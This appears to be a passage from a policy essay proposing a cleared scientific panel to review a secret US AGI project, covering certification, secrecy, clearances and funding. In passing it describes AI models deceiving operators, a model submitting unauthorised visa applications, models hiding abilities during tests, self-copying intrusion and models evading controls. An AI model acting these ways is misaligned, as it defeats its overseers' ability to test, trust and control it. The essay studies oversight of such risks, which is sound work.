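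The panel could say publicly what the model did, how long it took anyone to notice and which safeguards failed. How much outsiders could check would depend on whether the incident left traces elsewhere. According to Stan, the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Whoever received them should have records that Anthropic does not control. If a model deceived its operators inside a sealed building, nobody outside would have records of it.

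Officials have so far focused on incidents at companies. The Super Intelligence Force plans a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Its charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to notify, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to pass reports of serious incidents to Congress, Tech Policy Press reported. A state project would need a similar rule for reporting to Congress, because the government would otherwise report only to itself.

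### A safety method, from secret result to public replication

Outsiders need the least trust when the finding is a method that makes systems safer, because they can try it on models of their own. Suppose that the project has built a detector for deliberate falsehoods. It reads a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, and flags patterns that tend to appear when the model knows its answer is false. In the project's tests, the detector catches 90 per cent of deliberate falsehoods and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

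The panel would begin with ordinary certification, repeating the test on the secret model with questions on topics the detector had not seen. It would then start the translation by separating the method from everything that depends on the secret model, such as its size, design and training data. The remaining method is to collect true and deliberately false answers, record the activations, fit a simple classifier to them, and test it on new topics.

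Before publishing anything, panel members would then follow the recipe on several models that anyone can download. If it failed, they would know they had left out something important. If it worked, they would have to ask an official with the proper authority to approve releasing the recipe, the code and the results on public models. Agreeing in advance that safety methods that work on public models will be unclassified, unless an official can describe the harm, would save months of argument.

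Outside researchers could now repeat the experiment and find weaknesses that matter to the secret model. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of falsehoods in a small public model, 88 per cent in a medium one and 79 per cent in a large one. The rate falls as models grow, so researchers would have reason to doubt the 90 per cent reported for a secret model that is larger still. They could ask the panel what the project had done differently.

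The two published rates would also show how useful the detector is in practice. If one answer in 1,000 is a deliberate falsehood, then 100,000 answers contain 100 falsehoods, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. The share of its alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.08

or about one in twelve. A project with too few staff to investigate all the alarms might start ignoring them, and an outsider who had never seen the secret model could point this out.

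The public would still have to trust the panel that the detector works on the secret model, but this takes much less trust than accepting the whole finding. Other developers could also use the detector straight away. JASON had less to offer in 2019, when it listed the properties of plutonium that needed measuring, because outside physicists had no pits to measure.

### When the method reveals a capability

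Some methods would reveal more than the panel intends. A safeguard designed to stop a model from breaking into other computers and copying itself there suggests that the project has a model that can do this. The panel could instead describe the safeguard as protection against intrusion in general, if that is accurate and the method works on weaker models.

No such workaround exists if the recipe itself makes models more capable. Suppose the project finds a short course of extra training that stops a model from hiding its abilities during tests. Safety testers everywhere need this training because without it they may clear a dangerous model. But a rival laboratory could use it to get better performance from its own models, and a criminal could use it to recover abilities that a developer had tried to suppress.

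The panel could share a method like this with a few cleared testers at AI companies, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs about nuclear weapons. It could also publish the results on public models without revealing the method. Outsiders would learn that models can hide abilities from existing tests and that a remedy exists. But they could not replicate the remedy and would have to trust it as they would any secret test result, so the panel should not call such a method independently confirmed.

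How long to withhold a testing method depends on who benefits from the delay. If rivals would probably find the method within six months, keeping it secret gives the project a six-month advantage, while every other developer tests models with worse tools during that time. The panel could recommend a date for officials to reconsider the decision. It could also publish the number of methods it is withholding, without describing them.

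### Judgements of overall risk

A finding that the whole project is acceptably safe requires the most trust, because nobody can rerun a judgement of this kind. The panel would have to see the safety case, all the tests and incidents, the security arrangements, the planned uses of the model and any objections from staff.

The panel could still publish the structure of its reasoning. Suppose it estimates a 5 per cent chance that the model has dangerous aims, a 10 per cent chance that it would evade its controls if it did, and a 20 per cent chance that the result would then be a catastrophe. These invented figures give

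0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If each figure should really be three times as high, the answer becomes

0.15 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.027

or nearly 3 per cent. A single mistake, such as underestimating how capable the model is, could push all three figures up together. A reader who sees only "one in 1,000" cannot tell how fragile it is. Someone who sees the three figures can compare the second with public research on how well people control AI systems, and argue with it.

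Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that a separate team estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint, though she acknowledged that no established method exists. She drew on a 1983 National Research Council report on hazardous chemicals, which recommended that agencies distinguish between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Otherwise, officials who want a project to continue may understate the danger. The council did not want entirely separate staffs because it feared they would stop talking to each other, but Hastings-Woodhouse thought the stakes of AGI justified a separate team.

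A cleared panel could state how likely it thinks a disaster is, and why, without certifying that the project is "safe". Calling it safe means deciding how much danger other people should accept, and scientists have no special authority to decide that.

### Finding people who can serve

Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that build it, own shares in them or hope to work for them. A state project might make this worse by hiring most of the companies' staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and from independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. But there are few candidates, and METR and Redwood depend on the companies for access. She also warned against treating a strong publication record in machine learning as a qualification, since a survey of 111 AI experts found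 that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

The panel can include members who are not AI specialists. A statistician can check whether the project chose its test runs fairly, and a security engineer can examine its logs. JASON's 1995 study of nuclear tests included veterans of the weapons laboratories. A panel on AGI could similarly include a minority of members who had worked for developers, as long as it disclosed their ties and they had sold their shares.

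Foreign nationals are harder to include. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) pointed out that responding to an AI crisis would often require clearances open only to American citizens. Foreign scientists could still replicate published methods without a clearance, which is another reason to publish as many methods as possible. But they could not help certify a test result or judge the overall risk, so the panel would lose some of the best people for those jobs.

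Recruitment is also slow. The Institute for Law & AI says that even the government's faster ways of hiring experts usually take three to six months, which it considers far too long in a crisis. JASON avoids much of this delay by keeping a standing group of already cleared members. A panel for AGI would have to do the same, and clear more scientists than it expected to need.

### Losing a clearance

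The government can revoke a clearance more easily than it can remove a member of most independent boards. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing appeals from federal employees could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to Thomas Egan, who had then lost his job at a submarine base. The court wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on such decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

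Recent presidents rarely used this power against public critics, but Trump has used it repeatedly since January 2025. That April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency and had publicly vouched for the security of the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

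A scientist thinking of dissenting from a favourable review of a state AGI project would know about these cases. The Krebs order might worry her most, because it affected the critic's colleagues as well as the critic. Belonging to a panel that chose its own members would not protect her. The current Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and his office also sets clearance policy for the whole government.

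Under the *Egan* decision, Congress could still pass a law that lets the government suspend a panel member immediately on security grounds but requires it to send Congress the reasons and allow an appeal to officials outside the project. A president might argue that this law interfered with his constitutional powers, and it is uncertain how the courts would rule.

### Keeping up with the models

JASON does most of its work in the summer. A warhead hardly changes from one summer to the next, but an AGI project could train several new models in that time, and a certificate for an earlier model would not cover them.

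Some AI companies have dealt with this by repeating their tests whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grows by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse reported that the factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, which is only an assumption, a factor of four would require new tests after

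log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.6 years

or about seven months. A factor of two would require them in less than four. A certificate issued at the end of a summer session in August would therefore expire by March at the latest under Anthropic's factor, and before December under OpenAI's.

A standing panel that met throughout the year could manage this, especially if it had only one project to review. But the panel could still run late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal under which CAISI would test every advanced model before release, but developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A project that could move on without a finished review would have an incentive to deliver its evidence late. Making it wait would remove that incentive, but could delay the project by weeks in a race with another country.

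### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

A panel might make a secret project look better supervised than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that nobody should build AGI in secret. He predicted that a company and the White House would probably conceal AGI for months. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was trustworthy, and an even smaller group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The White House would bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak.

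Kokotajlo once thought secrecy would help, because announcing progress might make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying, just as Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not know about it. He wanted companies to publish their best internal test scores and a safety case that anyone could criticise. He also wanted them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they were using internally, without handing over the models themselves.

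Kokotajlo wanted to increase the brainpower devoted to the problem by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A cleared panel might add 20 people to the few dozen who already knew, so it would meet only a small part of this demand. Officials could also use the panel to argue against wider access, as NIST used the SKIPJACK reviewers to encourage people to accept the Clipper chip.

His argument about spies works well for safety cases because, as he pointed out, the reasons for thinking a system safe would not help a rival build one faster. The argument is weaker for a method that draws out hidden abilities, since a foreign government may know that a project exists without knowing its best techniques. Some of the 10,000 researchers would also probably be secretly working for someone else, though monitoring would limit what they could do.

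For most findings, letting thousands of researchers test the government's models would be better than relying on a panel. A panel is more useful when the government has already decided on secrecy, and for the few findings too dangerous to share widely. Its members could make the panel harder to misuse by refusing to give an overall verdict unless they had seen everything they asked for, and by publicly listing what they had not examined.

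### A design for the panel

Congress could set up a standing panel of about 15 cleared scientists in the law that funds the project. The panel would assess the project and publish its findings, while a separate body, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's board, would decide whether the project could continue. That way, the scientists wouldn't have to defend their own decisions. But their warnings would have no force unless that body acted on them, so the law should require the project to answer each recommendation in writing.

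**Appointment.** The National Academy of Sciences would choose the first members, and those members would choose their successors. The head of the project could not appoint or dismiss members. The White House picked the Vela panel even though it had a lot to lose from one of the possible answers, and DARPA tried to impose three members on JASON. The President appoints the members of the nuclear facilities board that Hastings-Woodhouse used as a model, so copying it exactly would leave too much power with the government that runs the project. Independent appointment would weaken security, because the project could exclude a scientist it distrusted only through the clearance process, and the appeal described above might reinstate someone unsuitable.

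**Funding.** Congress would appropriate several years of funding directly to the panel, including its fixed costs. JASON almost closed in 2019 when one Pentagon contract lapsed. The Federation of American Scientists observed in 2020 that demand for JASON's kind of independent evaluation is limited, so the panel's survival should not depend on agencies wanting its advice. Foreign governments could learn little from a published budget beyond roughly how much review the project needs.

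**Access.** Panel members would be able to run the models on the project's own machines, sample its records at random and interview staff without a manager present. In earlier cases, the Academies committee on Havana syndrome never saw JASON's report on the same subject, and the Vela panel's public report did not mention the fault in the satellite's memory. Staff could also bring concerns to the panel. One possible model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure in which three people review a technical disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested letting a representative speak for anyone who wants to remain anonymous.

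Panel members would need to see every part of the project, and this would weaken security more than any other feature of the panel. Secret projects usually limit how much any one person knows, so members with such broad knowledge would each be a valuable target for spies. The panel could reduce the danger by working only on site, taking no copies away and giving the most sensitive details to only two or three members. A spy who recruited one of those few would still do great damage.

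**Release.** The panel would announce each review when it began and publish an unclassified summary within 60 days of finishing. The law would bar the government from withholding these summaries under FOIA exemption (b)(5) or limiting their distribution. An official outside the project could remove individual sentences only by stating in writing what harm each would cause, and the panel could say publicly whether the cuts affected its conclusions. The NNSA took more than 16 months to post JASON's 2015 summary, and it blacked out the whole text of the 2026 one before releasing it.

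A fixed deadline gives officials less time to notice that several individually harmless facts together reveal a secret. An adversary can also infer from the announcement of a review that something important has happened. Reviews at set intervals would reveal less than reviews called after each breakthrough, though the panel would also need a way to hold emergency reviews.

**Dissent.** Every summary would state how many members disagreed and why, without classified details. In 1980 the public could read the Vela panel's conclusion but not the government studies that contradicted it. Published disagreement would help outsiders see which conclusions were shaky. It could also show a rival where the project's safeguards were weakest, so members might have to describe some objections only in general terms.

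**Congress.** The responsible committees would receive the full classified report on the same day as the project. Panel members could brief them in closed session without the project's permission, and the committees could add their own questions. An adviser on a secret AGI project could not argue from public information, as Garwin did when he testified against the supersonic transport. More legislators and staff would learn the project's secrets, making a leak more likely. Limiting the most sensitive parts to a few leaders would reduce that risk but leave fewer people able to act on a warning.

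Congress would have to pass this law while a president was asking it for money to build AGI, because it would have much less influence once the project was under way. In November, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the newly elected Democratic majorities would investigate the AI companies. Those majorities could also write a panel into a spending bill, although Trump, who has rejected calls for more regulation of AI, could veto it.
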